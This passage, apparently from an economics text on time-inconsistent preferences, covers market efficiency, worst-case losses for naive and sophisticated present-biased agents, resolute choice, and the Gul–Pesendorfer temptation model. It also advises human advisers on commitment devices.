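In *Efficiency and Equilibrium when Preferences are Time-Inconsistent*, Luttmer and Mariotti (2005) apply the Pareto criterion across consumers. They study an economy in which sophisticated consumers trade over three periods, and ask whether another allocation would make them better off, judged by their period-1 preferences.

If everyone has the same discount weights, consumers have no reason in period 2 to renegotiate an allocation that was efficient in period 1. An efficient allocation maximizes some weighted sum of the consumers' utilities. With common discount weights, it does this by dividing each period's goods to maximize the weighted sum for that period alone. By period 2 the consumers have changed how much they value one period relative to another, but the best division within each period stays the same.

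If consumers have different discount weights, this agreement holds only if D(2)/D(1)² is the same for all of them. Under β-δ discounting this ratio is 1/β, so consumers may differ in δ but not in β.

Markets also produce an efficient allocation if all consumers have the same discount weights and the same power utility function. In that case, the fraction of extra wealth that the next self would spend, which enters the generalized Euler equation, is the same for rich and poor. For most other utility functions, this fraction differs between rich and poor, and Luttmer and Mariotti prove that the market outcome is then inefficient except in special cases. The market outcome can also be inefficient if only some consumers are present-biased, even if all have log utility.

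This result is consistent with the savings example. Consumers in this economy can't store goods, so they can't all consume less in period 1 and more in period 3. The theorem is about how a market divides each period's goods between people, and a market can do that efficiently even if every consumer would like to bind their later selves.

### How much a sophisticated agent can lose

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, calculate the worst case for a sophisticated agent in a task with several steps, each of which has an immediate cost. They set δ = 1 and add up the costs at all dates with equal weight, which is how a self would judge the task before it began. By this standard, the agent's total cost is at most 1/β times the lowest possible total, or twice the minimum when β = 0.5.

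The proof works backward. Suppose the bound holds for every state that the next self could inherit.

1. Let the best first step cost o now and lead to a state from which the lowest possible cost is O. The minimum total is then o + O.
2. If the current self took this step, later selves would pay at most O/β. The current self multiplies this by β, so the step seems to cost it at most o + O.
3. The option it actually chooses must seem no more expensive than that.
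4. Since it multiplies later costs by β, an option's true cost is at most 1/β times what it seems to be. The total is therefore at most (o + O)/β.

In the report example, the minimum cost is 3, so the limit is 6. The sophisticated agent's cost is 5, and the naive agent's is 13. No such limit applies to naive agents, whose costs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Suppose the cost of a task starts at 1 and rises by half each week, with a deadline in week 20. A naive agent with β = 0.5 puts it off every week until the deadline, when the cost is about 2,200, while a sophisticated agent's cost is at most 1.5.

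But a sophisticated agent doesn't always do better than a naive one. Suppose someone with β = 0.5 can pay 10 today to begin a job, then finish it by paying either 1 tomorrow or 1.9 the day after. Or they can do nothing today and pay 21.8 tomorrow for the whole job.

The naive agent compares the discounted cost of beginning today, 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5, with that of waiting, 0.5 × 21.8 = 10.9, and begins today. Tomorrow they put off finishing because 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 is less than 1, so their total undiscounted cost is 11.9. The sophisticated agent foresees this delay, which raises the discounted cost of beginning today to 10 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 10.95, so they wait and incur a total cost of 21.8. Waiting is the correct choice by today's preferences, but its total cost is almost twice the naive agent's.

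Kleinberg and colleagues also consider people who misjudge their bias. A pessimist, whose estimate β̂ is below the true β, never expends more than 1/β̂ times the minimum effort. An optimist who overestimates β even slightly can do as badly as a fully naive agent.

The comparison reverses when each step brings an immediate reward instead of a cost. A naive agent always collects at least β times the highest possible total, but a sophisticated agent may collect very little. In the coupon example, the naive agent gets 8 out of a possible 13, and the sophisticated agent gets 3.

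The difference grows with the number of weeks. Suppose a coupon is valid for ten Saturdays, the first movie is worth 1, and each later movie is worth 1.9 times the one before. With β = 0.5, every self would rather go now than wait one week, so the sophisticated agent goes in week 1 and gets 1. The naive agent waits until week 9 and gets about 170. The best movie, in week 10, is worth about 323.

A small commitment solves the problem in this example. If the coupon isn't valid in week 9, the week-8 self will wait two weeks for a movie worth 3.6 times as much. Every earlier self will wait too, so the person gets the movie worth 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that removing a small fraction of the options can greatly reduce the worst possible loss.

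Larger rewards can also backfire. Suppose starting a project costs 3, and finishing it costs 3 in the next period or 5 in the period after that. Completion brings a reward R, which each self weights by 0.5, and an indifferent self goes ahead.

- If R = 9, nobody would pay 5 to finish late, so the second self finishes on time. The first self compares 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 with a reward it values at 4.5, and starts.
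- With R = 10, the third self would finish late, so the second self leaves the work to it. Starting now seems to cost 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 5.5 for a reward worth 5, and the first self refuses.
- The first self starts again once R reaches 11.

Raising the bonus from 9 to 10 would therefore stop a sophisticated worker from starting, because the higher bonus makes it credible that the work will be late.

### Keeping to a plan because it was adopted

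In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a different response to the conflict. A resolute agent knows that a later self will want to abandon the plan, but treats the original evaluation as decisive. Lotito illustrates this in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* with Hammond's example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person's first choice is to take the drug for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to start, and their last is addiction. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

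The naive agent starts and becomes addicted. The sophisticated agent never starts. The resolute agent starts and then stops as planned, although by then they would rather continue. If people can do this, consistent planning is too pessimistic, because it rules out a plan that the person could carry out.

The main objection is that the later self has no reason to comply. That self prefers to continue, and having once made a plan changes neither the outcomes nor its preferences among them. If breaking a resolution causes shame, the solver should subtract the shame from the later self's utility and run the backward procedure again. If the shame is great enough, the solution will then be to stop, and no separate theory of resolve is needed. Hey and Lotito say only that it would be interesting to know how people can force themselves to behave resolutely.

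A defender of resolute choice can reply that constant reconsideration leaves the person worse off at every date, as in the savings example. If all three selves would gain from spending 49, 33.3 and 17.7, the middle self has a reason to want to be someone who keeps to such plans. But once the first self has left 51, the middle self can take that benefit and still spend 34. Over an endless horizon, a self may keep to the plan for fear of setting off further lapses, but here the last self has no way to respond to a lapse.

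The utility the middle self would gain by deviating from a plan suggests how much resolve the plan needs. Under the plan that leaves the middle self with 51, spending 34 instead of the planned 33.3 raises its utility by only 0.0006. Under the precommitted plan it has 50, and spending 33.3 instead of the planned 25 raises its utility by 0.085. Following the first plan therefore takes much less self-control, and the middle self also has more reason to follow it, because it gains from that plan overall.

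### Temptation without changing preferences

In Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control model, there is no conflict between selves. The person has one set of preferences throughout, and the value of facing a set of options is the highest value, over the options x in the set, of

u(x) − α·[v(best) − v(x)]

where u(x) is how good the option is by the person's settled ranking, v(x) is how tempting it is, v(best) is the appeal of the most tempting option, and α measures how costly it is to resist.

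In week 3, the person chooses between seeing the great movie and waiting for the Depp movie. The settled values are 8 and 13, and the temptation values, which are those of the week-3 self, are 8 and 6.5. Seeing the great movie is worth 8 and waiting is worth 13 − 1.5α, so the person waits if α is below 3.3.

With α = 1, they wait, and the choice is worth 11.5. They would give up to 1.5 units to remove the great movie from the program, even though they would not have seen it. With α = 10, they give in, and removing the great movie is worth 5.

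With only one ranking, an adviser no longer has to decide which self's preferences matter. But the consumption path alone does not show how well off the person is. Two people may both see the Depp movie, one after an easy wait and the other after three weeks of effort. A commitment device can therefore help people who already keep to their plans, and an adviser who looks only for broken plans would miss these people.

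### Choosing between the approaches

For prediction, the choice between a naive and a sophisticated model should depend on evidence about how people expect to behave. Paying for a device that only restricts later choices is a sign of some sophistication. A more direct measure is to ask people to predict their choices and then record what they do, as Augenblick and Rabin did. If the predictions are mostly wrong, a naive or nearly naive model is the better starting point. Without such evidence, the modeler should solve the problem under both assumptions and for several values of β̂. The two assumptions give the same answer with log utility and a fixed stock, but answers two weeks apart in the report example.

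An adviser should not recommend the naive plan if the person is going to drop it. The naive path is useful for showing what will happen without advice.

The adviser should consider precommitment first if the person can bind later selves cheaply and knows enough about the future. The adviser can compare the device's cost with its value to today's self, and should then check how it affects later selves. A device that leaves them all better off is easy to recommend. If it helps today's self but makes a later self worse off, as the plan of 50, 25 and 25 does, the adviser needs a reason to side with today's self. One possible reason is that the person endorses the plan when asked well in advance. Someone who may need the money in an emergency should prefer a penalty or a partial lock to a complete one.

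When no suitable commitment device exists, the consistent plan is the best that today's self can rely on. It is most valuable for unpleasant tasks, where it limits how much a person can lose by delay. The adviser should base the plan on how the person has behaved in the past, not on how they expect to behave. If the true β is uncertain, a low estimate is safer than a high one for such tasks, because the loss from underestimating β is limited.

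Advisers need to take more care with immediate pleasures. If an adviser only told the naive coupon holder about their bias, the coupon holder would see the mediocre movie in week 1 instead of the great one in week 3. In such cases the adviser should look for a single later choice to restrict, such as the one in week 3, before encouraging the person to plan around their weaknesses.

A resolute plan is worth trying if the person has kept similar resolutions before and the temptation to break this one is small. The adviser should also work out what happens if the resolution fails. For the savings plan of 49, 33.3 and 17.7, failure lowers the first self's utility by only 0.0004, so trying risks little. In the drug example, failure means addiction, and the sophisticated choice is not to start.
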